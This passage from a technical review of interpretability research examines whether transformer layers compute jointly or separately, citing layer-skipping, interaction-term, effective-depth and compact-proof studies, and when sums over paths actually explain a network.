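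Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models use longer chains of computation on harder problems. To name the birthplace of a book's author, for example, a model must first identify the author, so questions with more such steps might engage later layers. They found no shift toward later layers on questions with a known number of steps or on competition math problems of increasing difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. They also trained linear maps to predict the stream of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, the only pair they compared. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers.

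The architecture doesn't rule out longer chains. Transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, but fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on arithmetic had little such effect. One pretrained model, Qwen 3 32B, also departed from the usual pattern. Its early layers hardly built on one another's results from earlier tokens, and layers from about the fortieth on combined what the early ones had accumulated.

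### Skipping layers in protein models

A similar pattern appears in transformers that have never processed human language. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the layer-skipping test to 26 protein models from seven families. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, and two of the families also take the protein's 3D structure as input. Some of the models predict the next amino acid, while others fill in masked ones. For the masked models, the researchers skipped layers at some positions and measured the effect at other, masked positions.

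In every family, at least some late layers had little effect on later computation. In the ESM2 family, this pattern was visible at 35 million parameters, clear at 150 million, and stronger in larger versions. ESM2 learns by filling in masked amino acids, so next-token prediction is not the cause.

Two families differed from the rest. In ProGen3, which uses only some of its weights for each token, the pattern did not get stronger with size. In ESM3, which takes both sequence and structure, the weakest effects came mainly from the first half of the model. The first 60% of its layers represented a protein's sequence and structure in very similar ways, but the two representations diverged in later layers. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers align the two kinds of input. If so, where layers act separately depends on the model's task as well as its residual design.

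### Running neighboring layers side by side

If two layers act separately, they should also work when neither receives the other's output. Running two neighboring layers in parallel gives f₂ the original stream y₀ instead of y₀ + f₁(y₀):

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀)

*Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) reports that long stretches of a language model's layers can run in parallel pairs with only a minor rise in perplexity. Parallel groups of three worked less well. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

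Running layers in parallel pairs tests quite directly whether they act separately, but the second layer in each pair misses only the first layer's output, and the next pair receives both outputs. The result shows that most layers can do without the latest update, a weaker property than not needing earlier layers at all. Groups of three do worse, as one would expect if layers need earlier outputs but can tolerate a short delay.

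### Three accounts of what extra layers do

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, asked why deeper language models predict better. They compared three accounts:

- Under compositional assembly, later layers build more abstract features out of earlier ones, and a deeper model adds new levels.
- Under procedural assembly, layers take small steps along a smooth path, as in the differential-equation view of image networks.
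- Under ensemble averaging, each layer makes a rough attempt at the same overall change, and the errors partly cancel.

They first measured the angle between the stream before and after each layer. In Pythia-410M, a 24-layer open model, the first and last layers each turned the stream by nearly 90 degrees, and most of the others turned it by roughly 26 degrees. This held for 99.6% of tokens. The remaining 0.4%, whose streams stopped changing early, were mostly the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers turned the stream less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

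Liu and colleagues took this as evidence against compositional assembly, under which simple inputs should need fewer layers and deeper models should add new kinds of steps. The inference is open to doubt because an angle measures how far a layer moves the stream, not what it computes, and a chain of dependent steps could also produce equal angles. Liu and colleagues allow for a milder kind of composition, in which groups of layers perform different functions and averaging happens within each group. In Pythia-12B, for example, one group of layers seems to retrieve facts about the Space Needle, and a later group extracts "Seattle" from them.

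Neighboring updates in the models had a large angle between them, so they were only weakly correlated. This is evidence against a smooth path, where successive updates point in nearly the same direction.

### Loss and the number of layers

The averaging account also predicts how fast the loss should fall with depth. Suppose each of ℓ layers contributes an error of size 1/ℓ. If the errors are independent, they add up to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the total error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead take small steps along a smooth path, each step has an error of about 1/ℓ², the total is about √ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^1.5, and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³.

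To find the exponent for real models, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + L₀

where m is the width of the stream, ℓ the number of layers, D the number of training tokens, and L₀ the loss that no model can avoid. The data came from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022. After leaving out the 40 results with the highest losses, they had 203 points and obtained a depth exponent β of 1.2 ± 0.3. Leaving the first and last layers out of the count gave 1.1 ± 0.2. With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

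They then trained small student networks, made of MLP blocks and 6 to 48 layers deep, to imitate a 128-layer teacher. When every teacher layer had its own random weights, there was no smooth path to learn. The exponent was about 1, and neighboring updates in the students were almost perpendicular, as in the language models. When all the teacher's layers shared weights, the path was smooth and the exponent reached 3 once training converged.

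The exponent is weaker support for averaging than the students' behavior might suggest. Students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 early in training, and it stayed low for longer when the teacher's predictions were sharply peaked. Language models often have to make sharply peaked predictions too, and their training may stop well before convergence. The Chinchilla models also got wider as they got deeper, with depth growing roughly as the 0.67th power of width, so the fit depends on its assumed formula to separate the effects of depth and width. The exponent was stable when Liu and colleagues resampled the data, but resampling cannot reveal a mistake in the formula.

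### A model built as an average

In a follow-up, *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how attention layers could end up averaging. Each of L layers searches the same list of examples for those most similar to a test item, retrieves their labels, and adds 1/L of the result to the stream. The harder of two tasks was to find the two most similar examples and average their labels. With softmax attention, the reducible part of the loss fell roughly as 1/L for every data distribution they tried. With linear attention, which cannot concentrate on a few examples, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers.

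Because the examples stay unchanged from layer to layer, the output is exactly the average of L separate predictions. Let A be the average squared error of one layer, and C the average product of the errors of two different layers. The squared error of the average is then

(1/L)A + (1 − 1/L)C = C + (A − C)/L

If A is 1 and C is 0.2, the error is 0.4 with four layers and 0.3 with eight, and it never falls below 0.2 however many layers there are. The formula is true of any average, but Peng and colleagues also found in experiments that A and C settled to constants as they added layers, so the gain from depth followed 1/L. They saw similar signs after relaxing some of the simplifications. However, the basic model cannot show whether layers tend to act separately, because its design allows little else.

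### Interaction terms in seven models

Kim and Lim measured joint computation directly with interaction terms, which are the parts of the output that appear only when all the layers in a set run. They computed these terms for every group of two to six neighboring layers in five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B, which all have public checkpoints from different stages of training. To compare checkpoints, they divided the size of each term by the size of the last layer's actual output. In the earlier example with f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x², the interaction term is 3 and the second block writes 4, so the ratio is 0.75.

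The table shows the average ratio at the start of training, or at the earliest available checkpoint, and at the end:

| Model | Two layers | Three layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

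The ratio rose in all 35 combinations of model and group size. In Pythia-1.4B, the rise began only after about 2 billion tokens of training, so the models learn this kind of joint computation.

A ratio of 0.54 does not mean that 54% of the last layer's output comes from interaction, because the interaction may point in a different direction from the rest of the output. The ratio can exceed 1, as it does for six layers in Pythia-6.9B. It can also rise only because the earlier layers write larger vectors relative to the stream and so change the last layer's input more, which the normalization does not correct for.

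The values for large groups are the hardest to interpret. A six-layer term adds and subtracts 32 outputs of the last layer, each computed with a different selection of the five earlier layers running. If the last layer responded erratically to these unusual inputs, the unpredictable parts would add up to about √32, or 5.7, times the size of one. A three-layer term combines only four outputs, so the factor would be 2. This difference alone would make the six-layer ratio 2.8 times as large as the three-layer ratio, and in Pythia-6.9B it was 2.6 times as large. The two-layer terms are more trustworthy because they compare the normal output with just one altered run. They grew between 1.6-fold and 2.1-fold, much less than the 64-fold growth of the six-layer terms in Pythia-6.9B.

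### Deleting the interaction

Kim and Lim also tested whether the models rely on these terms. They subtracted the interaction term from the stream right after the last layer of the group and measured perplexity. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same size at the same place. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the interaction term multiplied perplexity by 809, from 19.3 to about 15,600, while subtracting the random vector only doubled it.

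Deleting the interaction raised perplexity more than the random-vector control did in all 35 comparisons, but the 809-fold rise is an extreme case. In the median comparison, perplexity was about 2.5 times as high after the deletion as after the control. The difference was small for Amber-7B, where deleting the interaction for four layers multiplied perplexity by 1.1 and the control multiplied it by 1.04. For six layers in Pythia-6.9B, the deletion multiplied perplexity by 1,253 and the control multiplied it by 898, so almost any change of that size would have ruined the model.

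The deletion test shows that interaction terms are not just leftovers of the algebra, but it does not show that they matter more than what layers write on their own. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions mostly misses the directions that later layers use, so removing almost any meaningful part of a layer's output should do more harm than removing a random direction. A stricter control would remove an equally large piece of the layers' separate contributions.

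The measurements cover only neighboring layers, but an induction head and the previous-token head it relies on can be several layers apart. The measurements may therefore miss strong interactions between distant layers.

### Layers that undo their predecessors

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a different sign of joint computation in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They compared the directions of neighboring layers' outputs in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighboring layers wrote in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while layers further apart wrote in unrelated or slightly similar directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect.

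A cosine of −0.2 is much further from zero than chance would produce for vectors with 4,096 entries. If both outputs have the same length, the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one just added. The effect was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and appeared about a fifth of the way through. It was more common for tokens whose meaning depends on context, such as numbers and line breaks.

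Two layers' outputs could point in opposite directions just because both layers respond to the same input in opposite ways. To test whether the later layer responds to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, and the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. They interpret this to mean that each layer adds candidate features and the layers after it remove the unsuitable ones. Whether or not that interpretation is right, the experiment is good evidence that a layer's output depends on the layer just before it.

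The sign of the cosine also matters for the averaging account. If layers separately estimate the same update, the cosine between the vectors that consecutive layers write should be somewhat positive, or near zero if their errors are large, but not consistently negative.

### Why similar states do not mean idle layers

Another common argument for redundancy starts from the similarity of the stream at different depths. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show how misleading this can be. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of inputs relative to one another. It is 1 if the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. If ρ(k) is the average CKA between states k layers apart, the effective depth of a model with L layers is

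D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), summed over k from 1 to L − 1

This equals L if all states are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. It is 1.47 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model uses only one or two of them.

Gahtan and colleagues calculated what the number would be if every layer wrote something entirely new. Suppose that all updates are equally large and uncorrelated with one another. The stream after layer i is the sum of i updates, and the stream after a later layer j contains the same i updates plus j − i new ones. Their CKA works out to i/j. For three layers, the similarities are 1/2 between the first and second states, 2/3 between the second and third, and 1/3 between the first and third. So ρ(1) is 7/12, ρ(2) is 1/3, and

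D = 3 / (1 + 2(2/3 × 7/12 + 1/3 × 1/3)) = 3/2

For L layers, the sum in the denominator reduces to (2/L) Σ i/j over all pairs with i < j. For each j, the values of i from 1 to j − 1 add up to j(j − 1)/2, so dividing by j leaves (j − 1)/2. Adding these up over all j and multiplying by 2/L gives (L − 1)/2. The denominator is then (L + 1)/2, and

D = 2L/(L + 1)

This is below 2 for any number of layers. For 32 layers it is 1.94, so the value of 1.47 for Llama 3.1 8B is 24% below what completely diverse updates would give, rather than 95% below full use of its depth. Fifteen of sixteen language models were 21% to 44% below the value that completely diverse updates would give for their depth. The exception, Gemma-3-12B, also fell below it once Gahtan and colleagues corrected for unusually large vectors at the first token.

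Effective depth is low mostly because each layer adds its update to a running total, which happens even before training. With random weights, Llama 3.1 8B has an effective depth of about 1.1, lower than after training. Effective depth is also a poor guide to which layers a model can do without. When Gahtan and colleagues used it to choose eight layers of the model to skip, perplexity rose from 4.6 to almost 500,000. Skipping the layers that least change the direction of the residual stream raised it only to 56.

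### Correlated and uncorrelated updates

Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to correlated updates, while Liu and colleagues found only a weak correlation and Patrawala and colleagues found a slightly negative one. These results are compatible because they come from different measures.

Liu and colleagues, like Patrawala and colleagues, compared the directions of two updates for the same token. A cosine of −0.2 is an angle of about 102 degrees, fairly close to a right angle. CKA instead compares the arrangement of many inputs and ignores rotation. If the second layer always writes the first layer's update turned by 90 degrees in the same way, the cosine is 0 for every token, but the CKA is 1. If it writes the exact opposite, the cosine is −1 and the CKA is still 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, neighboring updates typically have a cosine of around −0.2 and an average CKA of 0.81.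 Gahtan and colleagues also averaged the stream over all the tokens in a passage before comparing layers, which emphasizes what the tokens share, such as the topic.

None of these correlations shows whether layers depend on one another. If two layers both write the same fixed vector whatever the input, their outputs have a cosine similarity of 1, even though neither layer affects the other. The similarity can also be 0 when one layer depends completely on the layer before it, for example if it writes a perpendicular vector only when the earlier layer has written something.

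| Study | Measurement | Can it detect dependence between layers? |
|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Change in later outputs when one layer is missing | Yes |
| *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* | Perplexity with neighbors in parallel | Yes, if it affects predictions |
| Liu and colleagues | Angles of the stream and its updates, loss against depth | Only indirectly |
| Kim and Lim | Interaction terms and their deletion | Yes, between neighbors |
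| Patrawala and colleagues | Cosine between neighboring outputs, response to a changed output | Yes, from the response |
| Gahtan and colleagues | Similarity of states and updates across inputs | No |

### Where a disagreement remains

For two neighboring layers, Csordás and colleagues measured the same quantity as Kim and Lim, although their methods appear very different. Both studies took the two-layer interaction term, which is the change that the first layer makes to the second layer's output, and divided it by the second layer's normal output. Csordás and colleagues found little dependence in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, while Kim and Lim's averages over whole models range from 0.52 to 0.80.

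Depth probably explains part of the difference. Kim and Lim's two-layer ratios were 0.69 and 0.80 in the 16-layer models, about 0.6 in the 24-layer models, and 0.52 to 0.55 in the 32-layer models. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that each layer changes the stream less in a deeper model. The ratio should be lower still in an 80-layer model.

Early layers commonly compute together and late layers more separately, though not in every model. In six of Kim and Lim's seven models, the group of four neighboring layers that interacted most started no later than layer 5, which agrees with the strong dependence that Csordás and colleagues found in the first half of Llama. In Amber-7B, however, the strongest group was layers 27 to 30 out of 32.

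The results for parallel pairs look harder to reconcile. Deleting a two-layer interaction term leaves x + f₁(x) + f₂(x), which is also what the two layers compute when run in parallel. This deletion multiplied perplexity by 2.3 to 218 in Kim and Lim's models, but *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* reports only minor damage from many parallel pairs. The two studies used different models and may have changed different layers. Kim and Lim give one factor for each model and group size, so a few sensitive groups of layers could account for much of the damage. Their layer-removal results make this plausible, since removing layers 2 and 3 of Pythia-6.9B raised perplexity from 19.3 to 178.5, while removing layers 27 and 28 raised it only to 32.4.

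The remaining conflict is about averaging. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers average within groups and that different groups do different jobs. Neighboring layers would usually belong to the same group, so they should depend on each other least. But Kim and Lim found considerable dependence between neighbors, and Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbors actively respond to each other. The loss could still fall with depth as averaging predicts if each layer corrects errors left by the one before, but then the layers would not be voting separately.

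### An experiment that could decide

A first step would be to run the existing tests on the same model and report the results for every pair of layers. Replacing a layer's output with its output on another text, instead of removing it, would keep the inputs to later layers closer to normal. These tests would show where trained layers depend on one another, but not whether good prediction requires that dependence. Layers trained together may rely on the specific outputs of their neighbors even if independent layers could have learned to predict equally well.

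To answer that question, researchers would have to train two series of language models, matched in width, training data and number of layers. In one series, each layer would receive the output of the previous layer as usual. In the other, the middle layers would form a fixed number of groups, and all layers in a group would receive the same input and add their outputs. Adding layers would then enlarge the groups without lengthening any chain of computation. Abdi and Nahavandi made a similar comparison with image classifiers and found that wide blocks could replace much of the depth but not all of it.

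If extra layers help by averaging, the loss should fall at about the same rate in both series. If they help by building on one another, the loss should fall faster in the ordinary series as the models get deeper. Kim and Lim suggest sharpening the test by varying the number of sequential steps a task requires. The advantage of the ordinary models should grow with the number of steps if the layers compute together, but stay close to zero if they average.

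## When does a sum over paths explain, and when does it only restate the computation?

Even if all the layers of a model acted separately, its output could still be a sum of too many terms for anyone to make sense of. The one-layer attention-only transformer is an example. Its only layer has no earlier layer to depend on, and for any given text its logits are exactly the sum of a direct path and 12 single-head terms. Elhage and colleagues say that whether they fully understand such a model depends on what "fully understand" means. They understand it the way one understands a giant linear regression from its weights, or a large database from knowing how to query it. No unknown algorithm remains, but the model contains too much to hold in one's head.

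Each of the 12 heads has an expanded OV matrix and an expanded QK matrix. With the direct path, that makes 25 tables of about 2.5 billion entries each, or more than 60 billion entries in all. The model itself has about 79 million numbers, so the expansion is roughly 800 times as large. But every entry in the expansion refers to words, so one can look up how much "keep" raises "mind", whereas a single number in the original value matrix means nothing on its own.

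*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues that a complete listing of a network's matrices should not count as an informative algorithm, even though a computer can run it, because an algorithm should be a succinct description of the programs that implement it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets the same requirement by defining an interpretation as a causal graph that explains the model's computation graph and is much smaller than it. The expanded one-layer model is clearly too large to meet this definition.

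### Tests for an explanation

An exact total is too weak a requirement, since the inclusion–exclusion terms of any system with switchable parts add up exactly. A sum over paths has a better claim to explain a network if it meets these conditions:

- A small number of terms reproduces the output to within a stated error.
- The same terms matter on different inputs.
- One can remove a term without changing the others.
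- Each term has a short description.
- The terms predict what happens when somebody changes the input or the network.

In the one-layer expansion, heads can be removed separately, because deleting one leaves the other 12 terms unchanged. Short descriptions of the heads work moderately well. "This head copies" fits 10 of the 12 heads, but it gives little information about most entries in their tables.

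With frozen attention, a sum over paths predicts poorly. Suppose a head gives two source tokens scores of 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Their OV entries for some output token are 5 and 1, so the head adds 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 1 = 4.5 to that token's logit. If the second source token is replaced with one that has the same OV entry but a score of 4, the frozen sum predicts no change. In the real model, the weights become 0.12 and 0.88, and the head adds only 1.5.

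The frozen sum doesn't explain why the head attended where it did. In a one-layer model, the QK tables supply the missing attention scores, so we can correct the prediction. In a deeper model, that correction requires a separate expansion.

### Large terms that cancel

When terms cancel each other, it is hard to find a few that approximate the output. If an output of 1 is the sum of +100 and −99, keeping only the larger term gives 100 instead of 1, and a 1% error in that term is as large as the output.

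This worry applies to real models. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured how much a model's components contribute for and against its predictions. In one language model, the opposing contributions were a median of 20 times the net result, and across the 18 models measured, they were seven times the net result.

With this much cancellation, the number of components needed to "explain 90%" depends mostly on which total is used. Suppose the contributions are +60, +40 and −99, which add up to 1. If the total is this net result, the first term alone is 60 times the total and easily passes 90%. If the total is the sum of the positive terms, 100, both positive terms are needed. If it is the sum of the absolute values, 199, all three terms are needed. In *Through the Looking Glass*, using the net result gave tens of components, while using the absolute total gave tens of thousands. The choice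 of total made more difference than the choice of model. Confident predictions also took fewer components to explain, so circuit sizes from two papers are hard to compare unless both report how confident the model was.

A short list of paths can leave out the long tail of small contributions as long as they keep canceling. Their total absolute size is enormous, but they add up to almost nothing. They may not cancel on another text, or after an ablation that removes some of them, so the short list has to be tested on inputs other than the one that produced it.

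A finer expansion can make cancellation worse. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) defines cancellation as the sum of all absolute contributions divided by the size of the net contribution, which is 199 for the pair +100 and −99. In an image classifier, cancellation was about three times as large for whole paths as for edges, and it was nearly the same in three networks trained from different random seeds. Cancellation can be larger for paths because a single edge may combine paths with opposite signs. If an edge combines paths that contribute 2 and −1, the edge contributes 1 and has a cancellation of 1, while the two paths have a cancellation of 3.

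### When the factored form is shorter

The path expansion multiplies out a product, and sometimes the product was the better description. Consider

(1 + a₁)(1 + a₂) … (1 + a₂₀)

In this form it takes 20 numbers to write down. Multiplied out, it has 1,048,576 terms.

Whether the expanded sum is useful depends on the values of a. If every a is 0.01, the product is 1.220, and the 21 shortest terms, which contain at most one a each, already add up to 1.200, so a reader could ignore the other million or so. If every a is 1, all the terms are equal, and it takes about 944,000 of them to reach 90% of the total.

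Even in the favorable case, the terms cannot vary independently. Setting a₃ to zero removes half of them, because half contain a₃. The system has 20 independent parts, but the expansion makes it look as if it had a million.

The one-layer model's tables are a milder case of the same thing. Each head has only 64 dimensions, so its OV table of 2.5 billion entries is the product of two thin matrices with 6.4 million entries in total. Elhage and colleagues hoped that some decomposition of this kind would make the tables readable, but they had not settled on one.

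*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes the preference for short forms an explicit objective. It defines a good explanation as one that is faithful to the model and has the smallest possible description length. It acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing capacity, which human readers don't have. A short description can therefore still take a person a very long time to work through.

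*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method that breaks a model's weights into small pieces and looks for the few that matter on each input. It warns that a short list of the parameters in use is only a proxy for a short account of the computation. For example, the weights of a layer with 20 ReLUs may fit on half a page, but the ReLUs can be on or off in up to about a million combinations, and the layer computes a different linear function in each.

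### Proof length as a measure of explanation

These tests leave it to judgment how few terms count as "few" and how short counts as "short". *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a quantitative criterion, which values an explanation by how much it shortens a proof of the model's performance.

The goal is to prove that the model's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes none. A good explanation should give a proof that is much shorter than brute force and a guarantee that is close to the true accuracy. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the arithmetic needed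 to compute the guarantee from the model's weights.

Their test model is a one-layer attention-only transformer with a single head, which must output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check all of them. They trained 151 of these models from different random starts, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The path expansion gives a QK circuit, an OV circuit and a direct path, and each turned out to be simple:

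- The QK circuit makes the head attend to large numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last in the sequence.
- The OV circuit copies. For every number above about 7, the largest entry in its row is the one for that same number, on average about 22 higher than the others.
- The direct path has entries of around 2.5 and hardly affects accuracy.

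On a difficult input such as 50, 49, 49, 49, the head gives about 53% of its attention to the 50 and the remaining 47% to the three 49s. On the average figures, the logit of 50 is then only about 1.5 higher than the logit of 49. The model gets this input right in practice, but an unfavorable direct path of size 2.5 could reverse the order, so a proof that allows for the worst direct path cannot count the input as correct.

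### What the split into paths saves

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The table gives averages over 151 models for some of them. The last column counts the free parameters one would still have to fill in from observation if the structure the proof assumes were correct.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
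| Split into paths ("cubic") | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Structure within the paths ("sub-cubic") | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, with each path's worst case taken separately | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Attention scores reduced to a few main directions | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |

The split accounts for most of the proof's efficiency, reducing the computation by a factor of about four million while weakening the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The proof also uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters, and that attention produces a weighted average. Because of the averaging, the proof only has to check sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the model is right on every such sequence built from an input's numbers, it is also right on the input. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube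 of the vocabulary size, regardless of sequence length.

To take less than cubic compute, a proof has to use what happens inside each path, for example that attention barely depends on the last number. This reduces the compute by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by 25 points.

Much of the loss comes from considering the paths one at a time. Suppose one path adds 0 in situation A and 10 in situation B, and another adds 10 in A and 0 in B. Their sum is always 10, but each path's worst case is 0, so adding the separate worst cases guarantees only 0. Gross and colleagues recover some of this loss by taking the part of the second path that depends only on the situation and adding it to the first before finding the worst case. In the example, this guarantees the full 10. In their models, it raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%. Analyzing the paths separately and then adding up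 the conclusions therefore weakens the guarantee, even though the logits are a plain sum over paths.

Among proofs of the same length, those based on more accurate explanations also gave better guarantees. For example, some proofs treat the attention scores as depending on a single direction, and their guarantees were higher for models where this was closer to true.

Gross and colleagues found no way to bound the OV circuit that took less computation than multiplying out its matrices. They connect this with a gap in their understanding, since they don't know how the head copies 64 different numbers through a stream of only 32 dimensions.

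### Errors that multiply in a proof

The most serious obstacle Gross and colleagues found is noise. Reducing the finished table of attention scores to one direction leaves a small error. Reducing the embedding, query and key matrices separately also leaves small errors, but the proof then has to allow for the worst way these could combine. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee useless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up in a given network.

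This makes a low guarantee hard to interpret. A short proof with a high guarantee is strong evidence that somebody has understood the model, but a guarantee near zero may mean either that the explanation is wrong or only that the error bounds were too loose. When Gross and colleagues simplified the direct path, for example, a standard error bound gave a guarantee of 0.0003%, while a more careful one gave 63.3%. They suggest that later work might settle for the typical case instead of the worst case.

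*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) still recommends compact proofs, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple, and can be used to evaluate a causal explanation regardless of how it was found. Gross and colleagues are more reserved, noting that the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the model, which the researchers had already worked out by ordinary methods.

Someone also has to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a set of learned features that reconstructs a model's activations at many layers from one shared list of active features. If the features acted separately, one could add up each feature's effect on the next layer to get the true output. Interactions between features make the true output differ from that sum, and the difference enters the proof as an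 error.

The paper drastically simplifies MLPs by keeping only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, trained on a 33-million-parameter model that generates children's stories, this feature supplied an average of 30% of a neuron's total input. Penalizing the other features during training raised the share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. With a moderate penalty, the largest features alone retained 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty halved the performance that the full set recovered in the layer tested.

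All these runs used the same story model and changed only the features, so how additive a network looks depends partly on the features used to describe it.

The guarantee is informative for a single MLP but remains vacuous for the whole model, because each layer can enlarge the errors it receives. If each layer could at most double them, an error of 0.01 after the first layer could grow to about 5 after nine more.

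### A small model that a few edges explain

The path expansion has clearly succeeded in a model that includes MLPs. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences in which each element is one of ten possible states. Each sequence came from one of K Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

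A model can approach this task by memorizing the K chains and working out which one it is seeing, or by estimating the odds from the sequence itself, which also works for new chains. Either approach can use the frequencies of single states or of neighboring pairs, which gives four strategies. We can write down the ideal prediction for each, so we can check which one a model follows. The models passed through several of these strategies during training.

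Gibson and colleagues then expanded the network into 23 edges between its blocks, with separate edges for the queries and keys of each attention block. They replaced what each edge carries with its average over a batch of sequences, one edge at a time, and kept the edges whose replacement changed the predictions most. Next they cut all the other edges at once, and tried adding or removing single edges until the circuit was about as small as it could be while still working.

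A few edges were enough for each strategy, and each circuit can be described briefly. In the simplest one, the first attention block averages over the sequence and the first MLP turns the average into a prediction. When a model memorizes chains by their pairs, the first layer encodes each pair, the second attention block averages these codes into a vector that identifies the chain, and the second MLP combines this vector with the current state.

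If the averaged vector identifies the chain, as that description implies, then swapping in the vector from a sequence of chain B should make the model continue a sequence of chain A as though it came from B. The model did this when the vectors were swapped.

To study how the pair-counting strategy arises, they also built a reduced model in which the prediction is a weighted sum over the four paths of a two-layer attention-only network:

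prediction = w_A × (current state) + w_B × (states moved by head 1) + w_C × (states moved by head 2) + w_D × (states moved by both)

The four weights are positive and sum to 1. Early in training, w_A falls to zero and the other three paths each output the overall frequencies of the states. After a sudden drop in the loss, the third path can perform the whole computation alone.

These four terms with plain meanings show the path view at its best, but the sum alone would not explain the drop. The third path becomes useful because head 1 learns to attend to the previous state and head 2 learns to use what head 1 wrote, as in an induction head. Both changes happen in the attention patterns. From equations for these patterns, Gibson and colleagues predicted that the drop should come later for longer sequences, at a time proportional to N/log N for length N. Training runs confirmed this for the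 reduced model and for a two-layer transformer without the first MLP, though the theory does not cover more elaborate optimizers and position encodings.

For models that had memorized 64 or 128 chains, the small circuit performed poorly, and adding edges improved it only gradually. Swapping chain vectors still worked as before, so the description in words held up better than the list of edges it came from.

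### Circuits in language models

Gibson and colleagues studied four-block models on one kind of task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined circuits in five language models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition, logic and science questions. Its two criteria for a circuit are that the same parts recur across examples of a task and that the circuit differs from those for other tasks.

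For each of 1,000 examples per task, the study scored every attention head and MLP block by its estimated effect and selected the top 10%. The circuit for a task consisted of the components selected for at least half the examples. The study then repeated this procedure for individual MLP neurons, using two scoring methods throughout.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 89% and 78% | 4% and 5% |
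| Extra accuracy lost by deleting a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29 and 27 points |

Each cell gives two numbers, one for each scoring method. Circuits of whole components recur reliably, but deleting one task's circuit hurts a second task almost as much as deleting the second task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons are specific to their task but change from example to example. Learned features, tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

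The scoring method also mattered a great deal. For whole components, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of the components that appeared in either. By comparison, circuits for two different tasks shared 56% under one of the methods.

These results count against presenting a list of heads and MLPs as the explanation of a behavior. All six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, which the model needs in order to work at all. Fourteen of these were MLP blocks, and one of the three heads mostly attended to the start of the text.

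I would not hold a lack of specificity against an explanation in every case, one might reply, and with some justice.

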